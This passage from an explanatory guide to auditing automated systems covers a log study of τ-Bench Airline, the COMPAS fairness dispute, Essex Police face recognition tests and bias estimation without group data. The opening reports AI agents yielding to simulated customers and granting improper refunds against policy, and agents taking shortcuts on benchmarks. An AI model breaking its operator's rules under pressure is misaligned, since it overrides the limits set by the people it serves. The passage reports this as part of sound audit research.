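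Their main example is τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer. The agent has to follow the airline's policies and make the right changes in a database. Kirgis and colleagues examined the logs of 13 models and found that 25 of the 50 tasks were flawed. Nine tasks had official answers that conflicted with the policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.

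The researchers scored agents by the share of tasks they got right in all five attempts. The average was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound ones, which is about 10.4 tasks and 10 tasks respectively. The agents therefore almost never passed a flawed task all five times, and the original 50-task score made them look about half as capable as they were on the sound tasks.

The corrected score may be somewhat too high. The researchers began their search with tasks that nearly every agent failed, so they were more likely to find broken tasks than tasks that agents passed when they should have failed. However, they checked every question by hand afterwards, and another team had independently found many of the same flaws.

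The logs also showed differences in behavior that weren't visible in the scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the airline's policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar benchmark scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that building better benchmarks is not enough, because nobody can foresee every shortcut an agent will find. They also argue that it matters how an agent succeeds, because a benchmark is supposed to predict future performance and a shortcut may stop working when the setting changes. The objection that only results matter in the real world is stronger for an audit of real outcomes, where the result is what the audit sets out to measure. Even there, an auditor can learn from a log that the agent broke a rule or that the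 answer key was wrong.

The best-supported objection to log analysis is that it depends on AI judges, which also make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues argue that looking for one specific behaviour in a log is much easier than doing the task. That is plausible, but the judge that accepted 37 of 63 unsupported claims also had a narrow question to answer. Kirgis and colleagues include a better safeguard in their guidelines, which is to compare the judge's labels with human labels on cases that were not used to write its instructions.

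## How do auditors show that errors fall more heavily on one group?

Most of the error rates discussed so far have been averages over everyone a system handled. To look for bias, an auditor calculates the rates separately for each group and compares them. But there are several kinds of error rate, and two groups can have similar rates of one kind and very different rates of another.

The best-known dispute of this kind is about COMPAS, a commercial tool that many US courts have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016, the investigative news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants and set out its evidence in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The developer, Northpointe, replied that the scores predicted about equally well for Black and white defendants.

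### How ProPublica checked the scores

COMPAS scores draw on 137 questions, according to ProPublica. Northpointe did not disclose how it calculated the scores, so the journalists audited the outcomes instead. They obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 through a public records request. They kept only the 11,757 pretrial assessments, because the county used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

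COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labels 1 to 4 as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. ProPublica counted both medium and high scores as flags because Northpointe wrote in its guide that supervision agencies take more interest in them than in low scores.

To find out who had reoffended, the journalists downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county court clerk's website and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong. They counted a defendant as a reoffender if the records showed an arrest for a new crime within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing. The error tables cover 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants, as classified by the sheriff's office.

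| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |
| New arrest, not flagged | 532 | 461 |
| No new arrest, flagged | 805 | 349 |
| No new arrest, not flagged | 990 | 1,139 |

### Five comparisons

An auditor can compare the two groups in at least five ways. The first four figures below come from ProPublica's counts. The fifth comes from *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017), which reanalysed the same data.

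| Measure | Question | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | What share of all defendants did COMPAS flag? | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | What share of those with no new arrest did it flag? | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | What share of those with a new arrest did it fail to flag? | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | What share of flagged defendants had a new arrest? | 63% | 59% |
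| Calibration | What share of defendants who scored 7 had a new arrest? | 61% | 60% |

The selection rate matters most to people who think the groups should share a benefit or burden equally. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers this measure well suited to hiring and university admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime.

The false positive rate measures how often a system wrongly flags defendants who would have stayed out of trouble. A false negative benefits the defendant but puts potential victims at risk. When a system offers a benefit, however, a false negative harms the person it misses. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) gives the example of a woman who would like to see an advert for football but whom an advertising system wrongly classifies as uninterested.

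Positive predictive value and calibration matter to judges, who need to know what a label or a score means. If a score of 7 meant a higher risk for one race than for the other, a judge would have a reason to treat defendants with the same score differently by race.

COMPAS failed a calibration check that compared women and men with the same score. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, report that fewer than 50% of women who scored 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men. A woman who scored 7 was about as risky as a man who scored 5, so a judge who took the scores at face value would have been too hard on women. Wisconsin avoids this by using separate tools for men and women.

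### Northpointe's reply

ProPublica based its case on false positive and false negative rates. Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged as higher risk. Among those who were arrested again, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have been rated low risk.

Northpointe argued that these were the wrong measures and that a risk label should be right equally often for both races. COMPAS did fairly well by that standard. Of the defendants it flagged, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants had a new arrest, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Its low-risk labels were wrong more often for Black defendants, 35% of whom had a new arrest, compared with 29% of white defendants.

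*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had applied its two-year cut-off incorrectly and kept too many reoffenders in the data. Correcting this lowered the overall share of reoffenders from 45.1% to 36.2%, so the positive predictive values in the table are too high. The false positive rate is calculated only among people without a new arrest, and the false negative rate only among people with one, so both barely changed and ProPublica's main finding still held.

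### Why both sides could be right

A hypothetical tool assesses two groups of 1,000 people with different reoffending rates. In each group, 60% of the people it flags reoffend, and it misses 40% of reoffenders.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 25% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 250 |
| Correct flags (60% of the row above) | 300 | 150 |
| All flags (correct flags are 60% of these) | 500 | 250 |
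| Wrong flags | 200 | 100 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 750 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 13% |

The first group has twice as many wrong flags among fewer people who don't reoffend, so its false positive rate is three times as high.

Chouldechova gives the general formula. In a group of N people with base rate p, there are pN reoffenders, and the tool correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them, where FNR is the false negative rate. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, where PPV is the positive predictive value. Multiplying these gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

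FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value and false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the tool never wrongly flags anyone. In ProPublica's data, the base rates of recidivism were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores with no threshold applied. Their three conditions were calibration in each group, the same average score for reoffenders in both groups, and the same average score for everyone else in both groups. A tool can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates, and it can come close only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

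### What an auditor can conclude

When base rates differ between groups, an imperfect tool will always fail at least one of these comparisons, so an auditor learns little from merely finding a gap. It is more useful to report which rates differ, by how much, and who is worse off. If the auditor publishes the full error table for each group, as ProPublica did, readers can calculate the rates they care about.

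It doesn't follow that the gap in false positive rates was harmless or that Northpointe could do nothing about it. The formula only links the rates, and people have to decide which of them should be equal. Chouldechova considers three options:

- **Let the false negative rates differ.** To bring the Black false positive rate down to the white one while keeping flags equally reliable, COMPAS would have had to miss about 70% of Black reoffenders instead of 28%.
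- **Let the false positive rates differ.** This is roughly what COMPAS did, although its false negative rates differed too.
- **Let the positive predictive values differ.** A court could do this by setting a different threshold for each group. Chouldechova thinks this may be the best option in some cases, because a small difference in predictive value leaves much more room to adjust the error rates.

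Base rates alone did not determine the size of the gap in false positive rates. If COMPAS had had the same positive predictive value and false negative rate for Black defendants as for white defendants, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have been 38% instead of 45%.

### The objection from risk distributions

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that unequal error rates are poor evidence of discrimination, because they also depend on how risk is spread within each group. In an invented example, everyone in two groups of 1,000 people has either a 60% or a 20% chance of reoffending. The tool estimates each person's risk exactly, and the court flags everyone whose risk is above 50%.

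| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People at 60% risk, all flagged | 500 | 200 |
| People at 20% risk, none flagged | 500 | 800 |
| Flagged people who do not reoffend | 200 | 80 |
| All people who do not reoffend | 600 | 720 |
| False positive rate | 33% | 11% |

The scores are as accurate as possible and the court holds everyone to the same standard, but group A's false positive rate is three times as high as group B's. To equalise the rates, the court would have to release some people in group A with a 60% risk or detain some in group B with a 20% risk.

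This can happen even when base rates are equal. A third group in which everyone had a 40% risk would have the same base rate as group A, but the court would flag none of its members, so its false positive rate would be zero.

Whether a court applies the same standard to everyone depends on how it treats people close to the threshold, but error rates also average over people far from it. Economists call this problem infra-marginality. It also affects tests of human decisions. In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) give the example of a bank whose minority borrowers repay more often than its white borrowers. This suggests that the bank demands more of minority applicants, but the repayment rates could differ without any discrimination. Using data on 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina, they show that the problem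 can produce misleading results in practice.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues trained a model to predict violent crime by defendants in Broward County, then simulated detaining the riskiest 30%, with one threshold for everyone. Among defendants who did not go on to commit a violent crime, this rule would have detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants. The researchers then equalized these false positive rates while still detaining 30% of defendants overall. They estimated that violent crime by released defendants would rise by 7%, and that 14% of the detainees would be people whom the single threshold would have released.

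A false positive rate can also fall without anyone being better off. Suppose police start arresting people in group A for minor drug offences, which brings 500 more people before the court, each with a 20% chance of reoffending, and the court releases them all. About 400 of them will not reoffend, so group A's false positive rate drops from 33% (200 of 600) to 20% (200 of 1,000), even though the court still wrongly flags the same 200 people.

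### What error rates still show

This objection is convincing but limited. A higher false positive rate for one group does not prove that a court or a tool applied a harsher standard to that group, but it does show that its members are more likely to be harmed by this kind of mistake.

Chouldechova considers a court that gives flagged defendants the longest sentence the guidelines allow and everyone else the shortest. If the two sentences differ by ten months, the 21-percentage-point gap in false positive rates in ProPublica's data means that, among defendants who do not reoffend, Black defendants serve about two months longer on average than white defendants. They would serve this extra time even if a difference in risk distributions explained it. Kleinberg and colleagues write that these people "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores".

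Differences in criminal history don't explain the whole gap. Among defendants with no new arrest, Chouldechova found that the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After she adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high. The remaining gap could reflect other information that COMPAS uses, so it doesn't prove that COMPAS applies a harsher standard to Black defendants.

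The objection also assumes that the scores are good estimates of risk, which calibration can't establish. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe a hypothetical official who wants to release every white defendant. Black and white defendants reoffend at the same rate, 20%. The official uses prior arrests to sort Black defendants into groups with a 10%, 20% or 40% risk, but ignores the records of white defendants and scores them all at 20%. The court detains anyone above 30%, so it jails only Black defendants, even though the scores are perfectly calibrated and the threshold is the same for everyone.

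Comparing error rates would reveal a disparity. If a fifth of the Black defendants are in the 40% group, the court detains 15% of the Black defendants who would not reoffend and none of the white ones. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found no evidence that any organisation does this on purpose, but they warn that carelessness can have the same effect. They recommend inspecting the algorithm as well as its decisions.

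*A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) proposes reducing the problem of infra-marginality by comparing groups on two rates at once. For COMPAS, the test would indicate discrimination against Black defendants if the tool flagged them more often and those flags were correct less often. In simulations, the test was nearly always correct when it indicated discrimination, but it was more often inconclusive when base rates differed a lot. It would be inconclusive on ProPublica's figures because COMPAS flagged Black defendants more often, but those flags were also correct slightly more often.

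Courts can also reduce the harm without choosing between the measures. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest collecting better data, raising the threshold for everyone, or making mistakes less harmful, for example by supervising risky defendants in the community instead of jailing them.

### Arrests as a record of crime

Both sides of the dispute used new arrests as ground truth, but COMPAS is meant to predict crime. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. Some defendants with no new arrest had probably reoffended without being caught.

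Arrest records can distort a comparison between groups if police catch one group's offenders more often. Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that heavier policing of minority neighbourhoods could lead to more arrests of Black people than of white people who commit the same crime. Neil and Zanger-Tishler say in *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment* (2024) that most research on bias in risk assessment tools still treats arrests as an unbiased measure of crime.

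ProPublica's table shows how much undetected reoffending could change the result. Suppose that police caught every Black reoffender but missed 240 white ones, whose scores were similar to those of the white reoffenders they caught. COMPAS would have flagged about 125 of the 240, and ProPublica would have wrongly counted those 125 as false positives. Counting all 240 as reoffenders lowers the white false positive rate from 23% to 18% and raises the white positive predictive value from 59% to 74%.

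The number 240 is invented, but a bias in this direction would weaken Northpointe's case more than ProPublica's. The gap in false positive rates would be wider than ProPublica reported. COMPAS's flags would also no longer be about equally reliable for the two groups, because flagged white defendants would be more likely to actually reoffend than flagged Black defendants.

One remedy is to count only serious crimes, for which arrests are probably a better guide to who offended. Corbett-Davies and colleagues cite research that found that the racial mix of people arrested for violent offences is in line with victims' reports. ProPublica also tested the separate COMPAS score for violent crime against violent offences alone. The false positive rates were 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants, so the gap did not depend on arrests for minor crimes. But flags for violent crime were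 right only about 20% of the time.

Auditors can also estimate the missing crimes. Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) developed a method for estimating how many offences go unobserved and how this distorts both the tools and their audits. An auditor without such an estimate can repeat the calculation above with several plausible numbers of unobserved offences and report whether the conclusion changes.

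### Choosing a measure

Auditors can start with what a flag does to the person. In Broward County, a flag could keep a defendant in jail, so the false positive rate measures the main harm to defendants. Federal probation officers use a different risk tool to decide who should get more help to stay out of trouble. A false negative denies a person that help, so an auditor of that tool should look first at the false negative rate. In hiring, the relevant measure under the law is often the selection rate.

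Pedreschi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, say that the choice of measure should take account of what the people affected stand to gain or lose, what they value and see as fair, and the law. These can conflict, so somebody has to decide which matters most. Vadlamani and colleagues used an auditing tool to confirm both ProPublica's and Northpointe's claims from the same data, and they warn that audits without a clear criterion can reach opposite conclusions. Choosing the main measure before seeing the results prevents an auditor from picking the one that gives the desired answer.

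The auditor should still report the other measures. According to *I think this is fair* (2025), nearly half of the studies that try to make AI systems fairer rely on a single measure, although improving one measure can make another worse.

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) explains that the right comparison also depends on why the groups differ. Suppose a disease causes the same symptoms in men and women but is more common in men. A model that uses only the symptoms will have the same false positive and false negative rates for both sexes, but its flags will be right more often for men. Suppose instead that the same symptoms mean the same risk for both sexes, but men have severe symptoms more often. An accurate model will then be calibrated for both sexes, but its error rates will generally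 differ, as they did for groups A and B.

Because even the best possible model can perform differently across groups, Pfohl and colleagues recommend adding a controlled comparison. The auditor compares the model's performance in one group with its performance in the whole population, reweighted to match that group's mix of characteristics. If the performance gap disappears, the mix of characteristics explains it. If the gap remains, group membership may carry information the model lacks.

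In a test on US census data, differences in people's characteristics explained much of the racial gap in how well a model predicted incomes above $50,000. They explained less of the gap for a model that predicted who had public health insurance, and adding race to that model improved its predictions for nearly every group. However, a model can pass the controlled comparison even if it fits one group badly because the training data included too few people from that group.

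An auditor who finds a gap still has to advise the operator what to do about it. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) criticises the usual rule of acting on the size of the observed gap alone. It proposes choosing between fixing the system, collecting more data, continuing to monitor and doing nothing, based on the size of the gap, how uncertain it is and how many people are in the group.

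## Why can two careful tests of one system disagree about bias?

The two sides in the COMPAS dispute compared different error rates. Two tests can also disagree when they compare the same rate for the same software at the same threshold. Essex Police, in south-east England, commissioned two such tests of its live face recognition.

The system films passers-by and compares each face with photographs on a watchlist of people the police want to find. It gives each comparison a score from 1 to 100, and a score of 55 or more raises an alert. An officer then compares the two pictures before anyone approaches the person.

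The force had little independent evidence of its own before these tests. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reports that critics faulted an earlier equality assessment for relying on tests of other forces' software. The critics also found that NIST, the US standards agency, had no information to support accuracy figures that the supplier, Corsight, had cited.

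Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey of the University of Cambridge found that the system recognised Black people on the watchlist significantly more often than people from other ethnic groups. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. But in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, found no significant difference between groups at a threshold of 55 and judged the software equitable at that setting.

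| | Cambridge | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Live cameras in Chelmsford, February 2025 | Video of five police deployments in London and Cardiff, summer 2022 |
| Participants | 188 | 401 |
| Observations | 2,251 | 3,988 |
| Hit rate at threshold 55 | 50.7% | 89.3% |
| Black hit rate minus white hit rate | About 10 points | 3.2 points |
| Significant? | Yes | No |

The hit rate is the share of passes by people on the watchlist that raise a correct alert, or 100% minus the false negative rate. It was higher for Black participants in both tests, but the tests differed in the size of the gap and in whether chance could explain it.

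### Two streets, two hit rates

Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the Cambridge team sent actors past cameras on marked police vans. The laboratory replayed old video through Corsight's software. That video was also recorded on real streets, during five police deployments in which 401 volunteers mixed with the crowd and walked past the cameras about ten times each.

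However, conditions in the video were favourable. The days were bright, and the organisers asked the volunteers not to look down at their phones as they approached. The watchlist photographs were custody-style portraits taken the same day. A real watchlist contains older pictures, and some come from the families of missing people, according to the force's own review, *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026).

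The hit rate varied with conditions even within the laboratory's test. It was 84% on one day in Oxford Street and 93% on another in Piccadilly Circus, a difference too large to be explained by chance. More Black volunteers attended on the Piccadilly day than on the others, so the day, rather than the software, may explain part of their higher hit rate. Comparing Black and white volunteers within each day would remove that effect.

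A small check by the police suggests that the Cambridge hit rate may be closer to everyday performance. After a false alert in Southend in October 2024, officers replayed that day's video with the threshold lowered from 55 to 40. The live system had raised five alerts, four of them correct. The replay flagged four more people who appeared to be on the watchlist, though the officers could not be certain. If they were, the live system had found at most four of eight. Eight people are too few to estimate a rate, but missing half of them would be a much larger loss than in the laboratory, where raising the threshold from 40 to 55 lowered the hit rate from 95% to 89%.

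The size of the watchlist probably does not explain the different hit rates. The National Physical Laboratory used about 180,000 photographs and expected nearly the same hit rate with 1,800. Essex's data ethics committee advised the force to bring the two teams together to work out why their results differed, according to ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025).

### How one difference can produce two gaps

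The different hit rates may explain much of why one gap is 10 points and the other is 3. Suppose the scores of people on the watchlist form a bell curve in each group, and Black people's scores are higher by a quarter of a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread).

In poor conditions, the threshold might fall in the middle of the white group's scores. The system would then find 50% of white people and 60% of Black people, a gap of 10 points. In good conditions, everyone's scores rise. If the system now finds 87.6% of white people, as in the laboratory's test, it finds about 92% of Black people, so the gap shrinks to just over 4 points.

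A small shift in scores matters most when many people are close to the threshold, so a gap measured in an easy test will tend to understate the gap in harder conditions. Real scores may not follow a bell curve, so this doesn't prove that both teams measured the same underlying difference.

### How many people a test needs

The largest gap in the laboratory's test was between the hit rates for Black men (94%) and white men (86%). A test's chance of detecting a real gap of a given size is called its statistical power, and researchers often aim for a power of 80%.

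For two hit rates p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power. With rates of 94% and 86%, the term in square brackets is 0.0564 + 0.1204, or 0.1768. The squared gap is 0.0064. The result is 7.84 × 0.1768 / 0.0064, or about 217 people per group.

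Small gaps are expensive to detect because the gap is squared. Halving it to 4 points would require roughly four times as many people.

The laboratory had only 51 Black men and 86 white men. But the figure of 217 assumes one walk per person, and the laboratory's volunteers each walked past about ten times. Repeated walks add information, though less than the same number of walks by different people would. For example, the system may miss someone every time if their watchlist photograph is a poor likeness.

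The laboratory allowed for this by calculating each person's hit rate and then averaging those rates. Its published margins of error imply that ten walks by one person gave about as much information as one walk each by three people. On that basis, its groups of 51 and 86 men were equivalent to roughly 150 and 260 independent walks, about enough to detect an 8-point gap between the two groups.

The strength of the Cambridge finding also depends partly on how the analysis handled repeated passes by the same actors, about 12 each. Treating the 2,251 observations as separate people would overstate the finding's certainty. If the actors' results clustered by person as strongly as the laboratory's, the correct interval would be nearly twice as wide as the one calculated that way.

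### Why "not significant" does not mean "equal"

The laboratory compared all six combinations of sex and ethnicity at once, rather than testing Black men against white men directly, and got a p-value of 0.15. If the groups had equal hit rates, chance would produce differences at least as large as those observed about 15% of the time, well above the 5% limit.

The six-group test was less sensitive to a gap between two of the groups than a test of those two alone would be, because the other four had similar rates. If the true hit rates were exactly those the laboratory observed, a repeat of its six-group test would find a significant difference only slightly more than half the time.

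However, a direct comparison of the two groups of men shows a gap of 7.8 points. The published margins of error give a 95% interval of about 3 to 13 points, so the gap would normally count as statistically significant.

But these were the highest and lowest of six groups, and anyone who picks the extremes after seeing the results is likely to find a gap. Six groups form 15 pairs, so a strict correction multiplies the p-value by 15. This gives about 0.04 if the calculation uses each group's own spread and about 0.2 if it assumes that all six groups have the same spread. Both methods are defensible, but only the first gives a value below 5%. The laboratory's data therefore give some but not conclusive evidence of a gap between Black and white men.

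The laboratory's results for men and women together show even more clearly that significance and size are different things.

| Threshold | Black hit rate | White hit rate | Gap | p-value for ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 97.4% | 94.2% | 3.2 points | 0.043 |
| 55 | 90.8% | 87.6% | 3.2 points | 0.23 |

The gap is the same at both thresholds, but only the result at 40 is statistically significant. One reason is that hit rates varied less from person to person at the lower threshold, so the laboratory could measure each group's average more precisely.

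To show that two groups are equal for practical purposes, an auditor has to decide in advance how large a gap is acceptable, then show that the whole interval for the gap lies within that limit. At a threshold of 55, the interval for the gap between Black and white volunteers runs from about −1 to 7 points. The true gap could be zero, but this result is not enough to claim that it is below 3 points.

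The distinction affects how the police use the system. Under Essex Police's April 2026 procedure (Essex Police, 2026), the threshold should ordinarily be at or above the value "where no FRT System bias is detected". A test with fewer people is less likely to detect bias, so relying on one would tend to permit more threshold settings.

### False alerts and the size of the watchlist

False alerts matter most to people who are not on the watchlist, because police may stop them by mistake. At a threshold of 55, the laboratory recorded seven false alerts, all from three people. The published rates imply that one Black woman caused five of them, and a Black man and an Asian man caused one each. No white volunteer set off a false alert. The laboratory found no significant difference between groups, but said there were too few alerts to reveal one.

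At lower thresholds there were enough alerts to see a pattern. At a threshold of 40, the system wrongly matched Black women on 10.2% of their walks and white women on 0.24%.

These rates apply to a watchlist of 180,000 photographs, far longer than any the police have used. Each photograph adds a chance of a false match, so the laboratory assumed that a list one-tenth as long would produce one-tenth as many false alerts. National police guidance suggests a limit of one false alert per 1,000 people. The laboratory judged a setting inequitable if differences between groups were significant and the worst-affected group exceeded that limit. In its test, Black women were the worst-affected group.

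| Threshold | False alerts, 18,000 photographs | Verdict | False alerts, 1,800 photographs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 375 | Not equitable | 1 in 3,700 | Equitable |
| 45 | 1 in 200 | Not equitable | 1 in 2,000 | Equitable |
| 40 | 1 in 98 | Not equitable | 1 in 970 | Not equitable |

At thresholds of 45 and 50, the same software passes with the shorter watchlist and fails with the longer one. The ratio between Black and white women's rates is the same for both lists, but the software passes with the shorter one because it would wrongly flag few people of any group. Judging harm by how many people would be wrongly flagged is reasonable, but a force that later expands its watchlist can't rely on the earlier result.

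The laboratory's watchlist also had equal numbers of Asian, Black and white faces, and a real watchlist with a different mix could produce different gaps between groups.

The Cambridge test recorded six false alerts, four of them for Black people, who made up 23.8% of observations. If the alerts were independent, four or more of the six would be for Black people by chance about 3% of the time. The researchers called the finding "suggestive rather than conclusive", as quoted in Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias*. That caution is sensible because the alerts may not be independent, since one person can set off several, as happened in the laboratory's test.

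Essex Police summarised both studies in *Live Facial Recognition* and said that neither had found evidence of disproportionate false identification. The summary omits the suggestive Cambridge result and the significant differences the laboratory found at thresholds of 50 and below.

### Can a higher hit rate be unfair?

A system may be biased if it correctly identifies people from one group more often than others, even though a correct match is not an error. Bland told Wilding and Booth that an offender who walked past the Essex cameras was more likely to be identified if they were Black, and that this warranted further investigation.

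The objection is to unequal enforcement. If 100 Black people and 100 white people wanted for the same offence walked past, a 10-point gap would let police arrest about ten more of the Black people. The white people the system missed would have escaped for a reason unrelated to what they did.

The contrary view is that people who are lawfully wanted have no right to be overlooked. On this view, the failure is that the system misses too many white suspects, and making it worse at finding Black suspects would help no one. The National Physical Laboratory also considers false alerts a greater concern for the people affected than missed identifications. Some people on the watchlist are missing and at risk of harm. A match usually benefits them, so among them the group with the lower hit rate is worse off.

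This view is most convincing when a court has ordered someone's arrest. But Essex's watchlists can also include people whom police suspect of committing an offence or of being about to commit one. If officers suspect Black people too readily, a higher hit rate for them will add to the effect of that mistake.

Both sides could welcome a system that found more white suspects without finding fewer Black ones. Lowering the threshold might partly achieve this, since it raises hit rates overall and can narrow the gap between the groups. But it would also increase false alerts, which fell mainly on Black women in the laboratory's test. Choosing a threshold is therefore partly a choice between unequal hit rates and unequal false alerts.

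### What Essex Police did

The force paused its deployments on 26 August 2025, and the public learned of the pause in March 2026 from an audit by the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator. The force told reporters it had stopped because of potential bias in the Cambridge results. Jennings also links the pause to three false alerts in nine days that August.

During the pause, Corsight changed its software and told the force that it had reduced the difference in hit rates. The evidence for this reduction is Corsight's own statement, which the earlier tests can't confirm. The force also tightened its image settings, so the system now rejects watchlist photographs with faces less than 100 pixels wide.

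The Cambridge researchers had suggested a threshold below 55, but the force kept 55 after consulting Paul Taylor, the national police scientific adviser. Taylor advised against going above 55, which would miss more offenders, and against going below 50 outside exceptional cases. He said that a threshold of 51 would find 1.7% more people, but that this might not justify a 0.23% increase in false alarms.

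That 0.23% appears to come from the laboratory's watchlist of 180,000 photographs. Essex's lists contain about 2,000, and at that size the same scaling gives an increase of about 0.003%, or one extra false alert for every 39,000 faces. The case for staying at 55 is therefore weaker than it looks from the quoted figures, at least for false alerts overall. The laboratory did not publish separate rates for each group at 51.

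### The force's own outcome data

Essex Police also reviewed the results of its earlier deployments and found no sign of a disparity between groups in what followed an alert, an intervention or an arrest.

This review could not have settled the disagreement about hit rates because, like Roseville's count of licence plate alerts, it left out everyone the system missed. The force also does not routinely record the demographics of its watchlists. Black and white people could be treated the same after an alert even if the system were much more likely to raise one for a Black person on the list.

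Outcome data are more useful for measuring false alerts, although the counts require careful interpretation. Jennings reports four false alerts among 2,586,230 faces. At the laboratory's estimated rate for a list of 1,800 photographs, there would have been about 45. The system may do better in practice than in the test, or the number of faces may include the same people many times. Police may also have failed to recognise some false alerts.

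The force's website gives a different total for the same 76 deployments, "more than 108,000 faces". That total is hard to reconcile with the 39,401 faces the system scanned in a single Southend deployment.

Essex resumed deployments in April 2026. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports 353,000 faces, 173 alerts, 143 interventions and 57 arrests over 22 deployments, relying on a company announcement. The other 30 alerts led to no intervention, so officers may never have confirmed those people's identities in person. The force's published record for one deployment also lists no incorrect alerts but one "incorrect intervention", which could be a data-entry mistake or could mean that officers stopped the wrong person after a correct alert.

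The force now plans to review alerts and interventions by age, sex and ethnicity every quarter. Repeating the Cambridge test with the changed software would show whether the gap in hit rates has narrowed. At a hit rate near 50%, a test needs about 390 independent people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap. The repeat test would therefore have to be larger than the original or carefully use repeated passes.

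### The national police database

The laboratory found much larger differences in another police system. Investigators use the Police National Database to compare a picture of a suspect, such as a still from a security camera, with more than 19 million custody photographs. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (December 2025) tested the database's face-matching algorithm, which came from a different company, Cognitec.

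At a lower threshold setting, the false positive rate (the share of searches for people not in the database that wrongly suggested a match) was 0.04% for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. For Black women it was 9.9%.

These gaps are so large that the choice of significance test makes little difference. They resemble the results for Corsight's software at a threshold of 40, where the rate for Black women was about 10%. An audit that tested either system only at a strict setting could have missed the problem.

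A false match in such a search can put an innocent person under suspicion. Wilding and Booth mention a man whom police arrested for a burglary 100 miles away, in a city he had never visited, after face-matching software confused him with another person of South Asian heritage.

Police had already tried a stricter threshold for the national database, but they reversed the change after the share of searches that produced potential leads fell from 56% to 14%. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces had complained about getting fewer potential suspects.

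The 42-point drop shows that the stricter setting hindered investigators, but not by how much. Wrong suggestions also count as leads, so the drop includes both genuine suspects whom police would no longer find and innocent people whom they would no longer investigate. To separate the two, an auditor could check how many of a sample of lost leads had identified the right person, then compare the results by ethnicity and sex.

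The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, has since bought a replacement algorithm. The ministry's *Summary* of the test says that the new algorithm can run at settings with "no significant demographic variation in performance", and that police have reissued guidance reminding trained users to check the system's suggestions themselves.

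## How is bias measured when group membership was never recorded?

To compare error rates between groups, an auditor has to know who belongs to which group. Many logs don't contain this information. Essex Police, for example, do not routinely record the ethnicity of people on their watchlists.

Sometimes group membership goes unrecorded because the law restricts asking about it. US credit card and car loan companies must show that they do not discriminate by race, but *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains that they may not ask applicants their race, except in voluntary questions used only to check compliance. Health plans may ask new members their race, but not existing members.

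Other organisations choose not to collect the data. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, does not record taxpayers' race or use it to decide whose tax returns to audit. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025) therefore had to estimate race from names and addresses. Their paper, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, found that the IRS nonetheless audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

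### Estimating race from a name and an address

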